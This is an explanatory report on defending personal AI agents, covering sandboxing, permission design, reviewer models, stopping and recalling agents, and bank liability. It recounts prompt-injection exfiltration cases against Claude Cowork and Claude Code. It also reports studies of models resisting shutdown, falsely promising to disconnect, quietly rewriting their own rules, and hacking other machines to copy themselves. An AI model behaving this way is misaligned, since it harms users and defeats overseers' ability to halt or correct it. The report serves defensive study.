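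An automated system looks for patterns in the records. If it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the activity but none of the text, and decides whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can share the text to appeal. As an exception to the privacy promise, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

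In *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*, Willing (2026) interprets the announcement partly as a dig at Anthropic. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin a wider rollout in September.

The design would spare most innocent people from having a stranger read their messages, but it gives OpenAI little basis for judging a flagged case. A wrongly flagged customer may have to give up the privacy they were promised to clear themselves. A dishonest customer would also receive the alerts, and might learn from them what the system detects.

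The system is also for organisations that build on OpenAI's models. If one of them sold a personal agent, the alert about the husband would presumably go to that organisation, which would then have to decide whether to read his conversations.

Private Safety Processing can't check a fully local agent because it works only on requests that pass through OpenAI's service. A user could delete a similar checker that ran on their own device, like any other local filter. If an agent used both a local model and OpenAI's, the system could cover only what the agent sent to OpenAI's, so the husband could still use the local model to monitor his wife and OpenAI's for everything else.

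## Permissions, isolation and checks that limit the damage

Attacks and ordinary mistakes will sometimes happen, and the damage will depend largely on what the agent can reach, so most people have good reason to limit its access. A husband who wants to use his agent to watch his wife won't set such limits.

Some limits hold even if an attacker completely controls the model. If the agent software never shows the model a bank password, no email can make the model reveal it. Other defences depend on a correct decision each time, either by a second model that reviews the agent's actions or by a user who reads every request for approval.

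### A separate machine and hidden passwords

A program that runs under a user's own account can usually open most of their files. The user could instead give the agent an old laptop, or a virtual machine that contains only the folders it needs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent, runs code in a virtual machine that has access to a folder the user picks, while the user's passwords stay outside.

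Meta divides each Muse user's cloud computer in two. An inner compartment holds the agent software, its tools and the user's files, while the services that hold passwords and check traffic run outside it. According to Sheasha (2026) in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, even full administrator rights inside the compartment give the agent no special powers outside it. In designs like this, the agent's request typically carries a placeholder, which a program outside the compartment replaces with the real password. Muse can also make purchases with a single-use card number, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*.

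Hiding a password stops a hijacked agent from giving it away, but the agent can still use the account, so it also needs limits on where it can send data. In the theft of the woman's bank details, the model requested a web address that contained her account number and balance. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a rule that would probably have caught this. The software automatically opens only addresses that an independent web crawler has already found in public, and no crawler would have found one with her balance in it. A list of trusted sites works less well, because many trusted sites forward visitors elsewhere. OpenAI's rule covers only leaks through the address, and it doesn't make a page's contents trustworthy.

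Attackers can also steal data through destinations that the agent needs to reach. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service, so its network filter allowed those connections. An outsider showed Anthropic that a malicious file could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account, which the filter didn't block. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the virtual machine's own key. A personal agent that is allowed to contact a mail provider has the same problem, since the provider will deliver mail to anyone.

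The best argument for isolation comes from a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting malicious instructions into it. Claude sent secret login keys to an outside address in 24 of 25 repeats of the prompt. Because the instructions came from the user, there was nothing unusual for a filter to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

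Virtual machines can have flaws too. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta's engineers found several vulnerabilities in the weeks before launch, at least one of which could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive internal databases. Several teams worked nights and weekends on fixes, which a Meta source called "half-baked". Meta said it was proud of its work on Muse's safety. An escape from a virtual machine on a company's servers can also expose other customers.

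Isolation also has drawbacks for the user. An agent can't find a document in a folder it can't open, and security software on the computer can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. But people can leave a confined agent alone for longer. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that limits where the agent can write files and blocks network access by default, requests for permission fell by 84%.

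### Securing an agent like an operating system

Operating systems have long had to run programs that nobody fully trusts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the same methods to agents. It treats the model as an untrusted user, skills as programs, and the agent software as the kernel, the part of an operating system that decides what each program may do. In this design, the agent software has to protect the system however badly the model behaves.

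Under this proposal, each tool would receive only the information it needs, instead of sharing one long text with the others. A weather skill would have to declare its permissions and couldn't access email. The agent also couldn't edit its own logs.

The researchers tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar programs, mostly with recommended settings. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

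| Agent software | Design | Succeeded | Failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Rewritten for security | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Very small program | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The comparison between OpenClaw and NemoClaw is the most useful, because NemoClaw is OpenClaw running inside a wrapper. The wrapper stopped five attacks, including ones that stole stored passwords or fetched arbitrary web pages. IronClaw did better partly because it lacks features that an attacker could have used, but its users have to do without those features too.

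All four programs let an attacker read another user's data and send unauthorised messages. The data access matters less if only one person uses the agent, but unauthorised messages are a danger to everyone. Pirch and colleagues used an open-weight Qwen model, then repeated the IronClaw tests with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the attacks still worked, so the weaknesses are mainly in the agent software. They tried only direct attacks, so a program that blocked one might still fail against an attacker who looked for a way around the defence.

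### Apple's limits on Mac agents

The operating system can also limit an agent, whatever the agent software allows. On a Mac, an app needs the user's permission to read protected data. But one permission, Full Disk Access, covers mail, messages and Safari's browsing history, so a user who grants it to let an agent read mail also gives the agent access to the other two.

The controls Apple announced on October 2, 2026 concern agents' access to these three kinds of data. Separate permissions would help a user who wants an agent to read mail but not messages. They would do little to restrict a connector that reads mail directly from the provider's servers, because that mail never passes through the Mac.

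Another program can also take over an agent that already has permission. In September, the security researcher Patrick Wardle found a flaw in Muse's Mac app that let malicious software on the computer steal the token used to control the agent. The software needed no special Mac permissions. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Wardle used a hijacked Muse session to get the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day.

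### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's lethal trifecta into a design rule. Without human supervision or another reliable check, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The last property includes changes as well as communication, so the rule also covers an attacker who wants the agent to delete files.

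In Meta's example of an agent that manages email, the developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. If these limits work, the protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves. For instance, an agent with no way to send messages can't email someone's bank statement to an attacker. But each option removes something people want. An agent that reads mail only from friends would miss a notice from an airline, and it could still receive malicious mail if a friend's account were hacked.

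The rule is harder to apply to an agent with persistent memory. A session that can't send mail could save the stranger's false address for the woman's accountant, and a later session that reads no outside mail could use it, even though each session seems to follow the rule. To prevent this, the software has to treat notes based on outside text as untrusted too.

Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. Always-on agents work mostly in the background, where Meta says the rule is difficult to apply because asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

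### One request through CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a design that lets an agent have all three properties but controls how data moves between them. A planning model produces the plan without reading any outside text, and a reading model processes outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and records where each value came from.

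Suppose the woman writes, "Email my accountant the total from the latest roof repair bill." The planning model would produce something like this:

```
bill    = find_latest_mail("roof repair bill")
total   = extract(bill, "total amount", type=number)
address = look_up_contact("accountant")
send_mail(to=address, text="Roof repair: $" + total)
```

The request then goes through these steps:

1. The planning model writes the four lines from her request and a list of tools. It hasn't read any of her mail.
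2. The interpreter runs the first line, finds the roofer's email and labels it as outside data.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the reading model, which returns 4,200. Hidden text in the email might tell it to send her bank statements to a stranger, but the reading model can't call any tools, and the interpreter accepts only a number from it. The number keeps the label "outside data".
4. The interpreter looks up the accountant's address and labels it as coming from her contacts.
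5. Before sending, the interpreter checks its rules. Suppose one of them allows mail only to addresses from her request or her contacts. The address passes, so the email goes out.

If the plan had taken the address from the roofer's email, the interpreter would have blocked the message or asked her first.

The attacker can still make the reading model return 5,200 instead of 4,200, and the accountant will get the wrong figure. If someone has already changed the address in her contacts, the check works only when the software has recorded where the new address came from. CaMeL treats what the user types as trusted, so it wouldn't by itself have recognised the instructions that Anthropic's employee pasted in.

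On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as office work and banking, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which would cause delays on a slow home computer. The drop in completed tasks could be larger for a personal agent. If a user asks it to "do whatever the landlord's email says", the planning model can't write a complete plan, because it isn't allowed to read the email. Many of the events that wake an always-on agent pose the same problem.

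### A second model that checks the first

A reviewing model can handle requests that fixed rules don't cover. Muse's reviewer, Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine as the agent but separately from it, and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel compares outgoing traffic with permissions the user has already given. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) adds that it distinguishes reading from writing and that permissions can expire. Because Sentinel checks traffic leaving the machine, it presumably can't catch a mistake that stays inside, such as overwriting a file in the agent's workspace.

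Dots have a similar layer. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "a separate check before dots act".

The most detailed figures on this kind of review come from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven rejections, Codex found a safer method in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Without the reviewer, it would have stopped to ask 720 times.

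These figures show how much time the reviewer saved, but not how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. Anthropic reports a catch rate for its own version, Claude Code's auto mode, which stops about 83% of "overeager" actions before they happen. If a reviewer caught the same share of the seven harmful errors a year estimated earlier for an always-on agent, about one would remain:

7.3 × (1 − 0.83) ≈ 1.2 a year

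That would be a large improvement, though a check on actions wouldn't catch false reports like the one about the scan.

A determined attacker is harder to stop, because the reviewer is also a model and can be fooled. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks for 12 published defences, including filters that screen text for prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero. Some newer models resist attacks much better on their own. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them. Adding a good reviewer to such a model should help further, unless the same attack fools both.

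### How often people approve without reading

Asking the user for permission is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people quickly get used to saying yes. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably fine.

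*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions when they installed it. The study is old and covers phones, but an agent asks for permission far more often.

Suppose the woman's agent asks for her approval before every action that is hard to reverse. At the error rate assumed earlier, she would approve about 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one she received, and few people would still be reading carefully by then.

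Asking for permission more often can make an agent less safe. Trębacz and colleagues warn that frustrated users switch to Full Access, a mode in which Codex has no enforced limits. Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude Code act without asking permission about twice as often as new users did, but also interrupted it more often. Relying on interruption can work for a programmer watching the screen, but a personal agent also runs overnight, when nobody is watching. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worried about users approving requests reflexively, so Muse asks about sensitive actions and lets previously authorised, lower-risk tasks continue.

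### Why "always allow" defeats detailed permissions

A permission can specify the account, action, recipient, amount, purpose and expiry time. According to Axios, Muse's permissions can cover just one task, service, transaction or period of time. But a user who taps "always allow" usually has one request in mind, and the software may turn that approval into a much broader rule.

For example, the agent might ask to email the dentist about moving an appointment. If the woman taps "always allow" and the software records "may send email", the agent can now also email her bank statements to a stranger, because the permission doesn't limit the recipient or the contents. The permission also restores the agent's ability to communicate, which the Rule of Two would have restricted.

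A reviewer such as Sentinel can't fully make up for this. If it checks actions against the user's permissions, it is less likely to ask the user for approval when a permission already covers the action. Matt Robb's "always allow" setting let Muse give a buyer his address without asking him first.

Putting expiry dates on permissions helps. OpenAI lets Codex users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the current session. An always-on agent never really ends its session, so a better default would be a permission such as "may email this dentist about appointment times until Friday". This takes longer to read than "always allow", so the software would have to suggest the wording and ask only about actions that matter.

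### Which defences work in each arrangement

| Defence | Hosted agent | Mixed setup | Fully local agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate or virtual machine | The company provides it | Works if the user sets it up | Works if the user sets it up |
| Passwords hidden from the model | Works if the company builds it | Works if the agent software supports it | Works if the agent software supports it |
| Mac permissions | Protect data on the Mac, but not connected cloud accounts | Same | Same |
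| Rule of Two and CaMeL | Work if the company builds them in | Work if the agent software supports them | Work if the agent software supports them |
| Reviewing model | The company runs and updates it | The user can add one, but its host may see the data | The user can add one if the computer has enough memory |
| User approval | Works if the user reads the requests | Same | Same |
| Limits set by a bank or card company | Work | Work | Work |
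| Who can switch off the agent's own limits | The company; the user can loosen permissions | The user | The user |

Most of these defences are outside the model, so open weights don't remove them. If someone retrains a model to ignore its safety training and runs it in the same virtual machine, the model still can't open a folder that the virtual machine doesn't contain. The main exception is training the model to resist planted text, which further training can undo.

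Users who run the agent software can switch off all its limits when they get frustrated. Limits set by a bank last longer because users can't change them without the bank.

### An agent that can read the bank account but not send messages

Suppose the woman wants her fully local agent to watch her spending and is willing to give up a lot of convenience. She puts the agent software in a virtual machine with no general internet access, where the software can contact only the model and three small programs that run outside the virtual machine.

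One program reads her bank transactions with a read-only access token issued by her bank. The agent never receives the token, and the bank would refuse a transfer made with it. Another program fetches her mail but can't send, delete or change anything. A third buys household goods from two shops, using a card that its issuer has capped at $100 a month. This program accepts only a product and a quantity, and delivers only to her home. The agent's summaries reach her phone as plain text, because a link could leak her data when she tapped it.

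If a stranger's email took over the model, the stranger still couldn't move money or receive her bank statements. At worst, the stranger could make the agent buy $100 of unwanted detergent, or $1,200 worth over a year if she never noticed. The stranger could also make the agent leave an urgent email out of the summary or give her a false balance, so she would still need to check her bank's own app now and then. Someone who broke into the computer itself could get around the virtual machine and read her transactions, but couldn't make a transfer with the read-only token.

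The agent can still notice that she has paid the electricity bill twice and draft a complaint for her to send. It can't pay a bill, request the $300 refund on her television, reply to her manager, rebook her scan, negotiate with the man buying her desk or search the web. If an airline moves her flight overnight, the agent can tell her at seven, but it can't look for other flights or hold a seat, and the good options may be gone by then.

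## Stopping, correcting and recalling an agent

Limits like these reduce the damage an agent can do, but when it goes wrong, someone may still have to halt it at once, change how it behaves from then on, or withdraw a faulty model from everyone who uses it. Different people hold these three powers in each arrangement.

| Power | Hosted agent | Mixed setup | Fully local agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the agent now | The company, or the user through its app | The user; the model's host can also stop answering | The user |
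| Change how it behaves | The company; the user within its settings | The user for the software and memory; the host for the model | The user |
| Withdraw a faulty model from everyone | The company | The host, for its own customers | Nobody |

In the mixed setup, if the host stops responding, the agent software keeps running but has no model to choose its next step until the user connects another one.

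### Why a typed "stop" can fail

Typing "stop" may not halt an agent that people control by chat, because the message has to pass through the software that is causing the trouble, and often through the model too. It didn't work for Summer Yue, who had to run to her computer to halt her agent.

OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists phrases that end a run, including "stop", "please stop" and "do not do that". A phrase works only if it is the entire message. "Stop deleting my sister's emails" isn't on the list, so the software would presumably treat it as an ordinary message.

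By default, an ordinary message sent during a run doesn't interrupt a tool that is already working. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the software first carries out all the tool calls the model has just requested, then adds the message to the text for the model's next step in the same run. If one of those calls runs a script that deletes 5,000 emails, the script may finish before the model receives the message.

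The model may misunderstand an instruction to stop or change a task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions.

A recognised stop command can also leave part of the work running. Agents can hand pieces of a task to sub-agents, which are separate runs of the model. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, typing "/stop" in the chat that started the work also cancels its active sub-agents, but commands that the agent deliberately started in the background keep running. If some cancellations fail, the software reports how many. OpenClaw's *Cron* describes how scheduled jobs can run in their own sessions, so a job set for 7 a.m. may still run after someone stops a chat at midnight.

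Cutting the power is more reliable because neither the model nor the agent software has to cooperate. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent halt instructions to agents in the middle of a server check. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, carried on in all 40 runs. When the instruction arrived as a chat message, they always acknowledged it but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. In a further test with six models, agents stopped 23% of the time when asked, and in all 120 runs when a program outside the model ended the loop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends stop mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with.

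Cutting the power can't recall a sent email or cancel a transfer the bank has accepted. A hosted agent keeps running on the company's server even when the user turns off her phone. OpenClaw can also resume sub-agents interrupted by a restart, unless the user had explicitly stopped them. A user who suspects an attack therefore also has to cut off the agent's access to her accounts.

### What to do about a compromised agent

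Suppose the woman is at work when her bank texts her about a transfer she didn't make. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* recommends stopping the agent, then replacing its credentials, then checking the logs. Adding her outside accounts gives an order like this:

1. **Cut the agent off.** She asks her partner to disconnect the home computer from the internet and end the agent software's process. With a hosted agent, she would use the company's stop control.
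2. **Call the bank.** It can freeze her cards and may still be able to stop the transfer.
3. **Revoke access from another device.** On her phone, she opens her email provider's website, removes the agent from the list of connected apps, signs out every other session and changes the password. Email comes first because whoever controls it can reset her other passwords. Changing the password alone may not be enough, since some access tokens keep working afterwards. She doesn't use the home computer because malicious software there could record the new password.
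4. **Replace the remaining keys.** These include the agent's login for the model and the password for its gateway. OpenClaw refuses to resume interrupted work that a user authorised with an old gateway password.
5. **Check what went out.** She looks at sent and deleted mail, forwarding rules, orders, payments and shared files on the providers' own websites, because the agent's account of events may be false. She also copies its logs and transcripts before deleting anything.
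6. **Warn the people affected.** If her accountant received a false message, a phone call may stop a second loss.
7. **Rebuild before reconnecting.** She restores the memory, instructions, skills and scheduled jobs from a backup made before the attack, then reconnects one account at a time.

The second and third steps help even if the attacker has copied her access tokens to another machine, in which case unplugging her own computer won't help. She can do them much faster if she has a list of the connected accounts stored somewhere other than her computer.

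### Agents that edit their own instructions

Stopping an agent doesn't correct it. To change how her agent behaves, the woman can write a rule in its instruction files, but an OpenClaw agent can edit those files itself. Wang, Tu and colleagues describe this ability as central to the agent's design.

A correction can therefore weaken without any attack. Suppose a user writes "never reply to my manager without asking me" in a file the agent can edit. Over the next two months, she approves every draft. The agent notes that she always approves these replies, and later rewrites the rule as "ask before sending unusual replies to her manager". Each edit seems reasonable, and she may not open the file again until the agent sends a message she would have stopped.

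Telling the agent to leave the files alone isn't a good solution, because the model has to decide which changes the instruction forbids. When Wang, Tu and colleagues told agents to wait for approval, the agents also rejected most legitimate changes.

The operating system can protect a rule more precisely. If the woman makes the rules file read-only for the account the agent runs under, the agent can still add to its memory but can't rewrite the rule. A note in memory might contradict the rule, so it would also help if the software showed her the changes to memory each week.

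A company that hosts an agent can keep its own rules out of the agent's reach in the same way. With open weights, a user can also fine-tune the model, and editing a memory file won't undo the change. But fine-tuning takes skill and can weaken other trained behaviour, so it is a poor way to correct one habit.

### Do models resist being shut down?

Some models have kept working when told to stop, whether by a user or in a test. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses the best-known experiment, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues first reported in 2025. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

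Instructing the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. Much of the resistance was therefore probably due to confusion about which instruction took priority. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two other studies of self-preservation and rated their evidence consistent but weak, because the scenarios may have prompted the behaviour.

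Tests from autumn 2026 covered more situations and more open-weight models. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and checked whether the model's next response was to stop. In the main test, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. In a second test, it had no way to check. In a third, the researchers hid a stop request in a file the agent was reading, and the right response was to ignore it. The table shows results for command-line tasks. The first three models have open weights.

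| Model | Didn't stop, signature available | Didn't stop, no signature | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

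When stop requests were unsigned, several models that readily obeyed their operator also stopped for a stranger, so anyone who could email such an agent might be able to switch it off. Signatures helped most models a great deal, but some models confirmed that a request was genuine and kept working anyway, often to finish the task. In recordings of real programming sessions, Qwen failed to stop 18.2% of the time after the plain request "Stop now, please."

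The open-weight models did worst when a signature was available, which matters to people who run them at home. But Biyani and colleagues tested only software tasks and scored the response to a single request, whereas a user could ask again.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a different situation, in which a simulated person left the agent to carry out a decision about itself, such as shutting down or handing its work to a replacement. Across 15 models, agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of runs. The five open-weight models ranked between third and eighth worst. The two worst models were closed, as was the best, Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted in 4% of runs.

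Agents resisted most often, in 69% of runs, when they had to give up access or computing power. In 35% of all cases of resistance, the agent promised to take the step and never did. A user who wants her agent off her bank account should therefore disconnect it through the bank instead of asking the agent to disconnect itself. Permissions that expire by default should also help. When a change would happen unless the agent blocked it, fewer than half of the agents that resisted prevented it, compared with 82% when the change required the agent to act.

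The 26.4% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because most scenarios combined several pressures to resist. Zhang and colleagues also don't claim that the models want to survive. A coding agent told to delete itself and its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when that memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes. Many users would welcome an objection in that case, provided the agent raised it openly and then followed their decision.

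### Can an agent copy itself to another machine?

A power cut would have stopped any model in these tests unless it was also running somewhere else. In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues tested whether models could break into another computer and set up a working copy of themselves there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B in 19%. With refusals counted as failures, the rates were 27% and 7%. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to three others, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

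Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, but it was installing Qwen's weights because it had no access to its own. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) points out that an agent built on a closed model can copy its software and settings without moving a large model. But every copy still has to call the company's service, so the company can stop them all by closing the account. Copies that run on open weights have to be found and shut down separately.

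The conditions made copying much easier than it would be in the real world. The researchers told the models to copy themselves and gave them the address of the target, which had a deliberate flaw, no defences and a suitable graphics processor. Air and colleagues also note that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, although success rates on its copying tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, however, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they were given control of a computing cluster as agents and put under operational pressure.

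Home hardware limits where a copy could run. Even at 4 bits per weight, Muse Spark Open would need 408 GB, which is too much for a neighbour's laptop. Qwen3.6-27B would need only about 14 GB, which a good gaming computer has.

Rented computing removes the hardware limit for anyone who can pay. Eight processors with 80 GB each would hold the compressed Muse Spark Open, and at $3 an hour each they would cost:

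8 × $3 × 24 × 30 = $17,280 a month

That is close to the price of two Mac Studios, and a bill that size is hard to hide. The processor that ran Qwen3.6-27B rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so a payment card capped at $100 would cover 50 to 100 hours of use.

Because the model's weights are public, a copy of them matters less to the woman than a copy of her memory files and access tokens. Revoking the tokens would stop a copy of the agent running elsewhere from using her accounts, but that copy would still have whatever her agent had saved.

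### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

If the company that runs a hosted agent finds a dangerous flaw in its model, it can move every user to another version within hours. Hadley (2026) notes in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a hosted model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what. The developer of an open-weight model can remove its own download page and publish a repaired version, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

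Suppose 100,000 people run a faulty version at home, and each week a tenth of those still using it switch to the repaired one. After half a year, the number left would be:

100,000 × 0.9^26 ≈ 6,500

This is optimistic, because it assumes that everyone eventually hears about the flaw. Many people use compressed or altered copies under other names, and may not know which original theirs came from. The publishers of those copies would have to repair them too. Some people will keep the old version because they want the behaviour the developer considers a flaw.

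### Who can still intervene

A fully local agent still depends on other companies whenever it does anything outside the home, and each company can see and stop part of what it does.

| Who | What they can do | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model libraries | Remove a model or add a warning | Downloads and publicly shared altered copies | What people do with a copy |
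| Companies that host the model | Drop a faulty version, close accounts | Requests to their own service | Copies running elsewhere |
| Companies that rent out computers | Shut down a machine | The customer, the bill and the amount of traffic | What the model reads and writes |
| Banks and card companies | Block payments, freeze cards | Amounts, recipients and times | Whether an agent made the payment, and why |
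| Email and messaging services | Suspend accounts, revoke the agent's access | Who writes to whom, and the text unless it is end-to-end encrypted | What the agent does with messages it has read |
| App stores and makers of operating systems | Remove or block apps, tighten permissions | Apps they distribute | Most of what an agent does inside an app |

Meta offers Muse Spark Open's weights through four libraries, including Hugging Face, and names seven companies that host the model. If all eleven withdrew a faulty version, new users would struggle to find it and people who rent access would lose it, but anyone who had already downloaded a copy could keep running it. *Guardrails Under Test* proposes extending safety obligations to companies that host models, but those obligations, however strict, would not affect copies that people run themselves.

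None of these companies has enough information to understand a problem on its own. If a faulty model makes agents pay some invoices twice, each bank sees a few duplicate payments among millions. The company running a model library can see how often people have downloaded the model, but not that it is causing the payments. Somebody has to connect the payments to the model, most likely after users complain publicly.

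These companies can also cut off people who have done nothing wrong. If a bank blocked all agents after a wave of fraud, a man who can't type would lose the help he relies on to pay his bills.

### The case for leaving control with the user

Advocates of open weights argue that users have more control when no company can change their agent without consent. Meta's release announcement describes the "freedom to run advanced models wherever, including at home". A company that can repair a flaw overnight can also remove a feature someone needs, make the agent favour certain shops, or end the service.

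This argument is largely right about halting and changing an agent. Someone who runs a fully local agent can cut its power without asking anyone, read the instructions it follows, and keep a version they have tested. But they need enough skill to find the background jobs and protect the rules file. A hosted agent may be easier for other people to stop, if the company has built a good stop button.

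The argument for letting the user decide is weaker when a faulty model is being withdrawn, because other people are also at risk. She can accept the risk that her agent will sometimes send private messages to the wrong person, but the friends who wrote those messages haven't accepted it.

Agent software could restore part of this lost power without taking control away from the user. Each time it started, it could check a public list of versions with known flaws, explain any problem and offer a replacement. It could download the whole list, so it wouldn't have to send anything about the user. The woman would probably accept the replacement, as most people accept browser updates, but someone who used the old version because it helped him commit fraud would decline.

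## Who is responsible in law

When an agent does harm, someone has to bear the loss. Suppose the woman's fully local agent runs on OpenClaw with an open-weight model, and she has given it her bank username and password. It pays people through a skill that a stranger wrote. Her mail includes a message from a friend who has lymphoma and has told hardly anyone.

One night a fraudster posing as the friend's brother writes that she is in hospital and that he is collecting money for her treatment. The agent treats the message as genuine and sends him $2,000 with a kind note that names her disease. By morning the woman has lost the money and the fraudster knows her friend's diagnosis.

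The fraudster is liable to both the woman and the friend, but people like him are hard to find. The woman will therefore seek compensation from her bank and from whoever made the parts of her agent, and the friend may seek it from the woman.

### The $2,000 and the bank

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E govern most electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. If a transfer was unauthorised, the bank bears most of the loss. A customer who promptly reports a stolen card or password loses at most $50, and the bank has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorised. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* bars the bank from charging her even the $50 unless it gave her certain disclosures beforehand.

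The woman's claim depends on what "unauthorised" means. In the regulation written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer started without actual authority and that gave the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom she gave her card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make them. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, makes the consumer "fully liable" when, for example, a family member or co-worker goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

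If she had given her password to a cousin who sent the $2,000, she would clearly bear the loss. An agent is harder to classify, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court could see the transfer in at least three ways.

| View of the transfer | Status under Regulation E | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is her tool, so she made the transfer herself | Authorised | The woman |
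| The agent is like a cousin with her password | Excluded from "unauthorised" | The woman |
| The fraudster made the transfer through her agent | Unauthorised | The bank, except for a small share if she reports it promptly |

The argument for holding the fraudster responsible is weak on these facts. He only asked for money, and the agent decided to pay, much as a person might fall for the same story. Regulation E generally doesn't protect people whom a fraudster persuades to send money themselves. The customer's case would be stronger if he had taken over the agent by prompt injection, because the regulation's commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it got the means of access through fraud or robbery. But the bank would reply that he never had her password.

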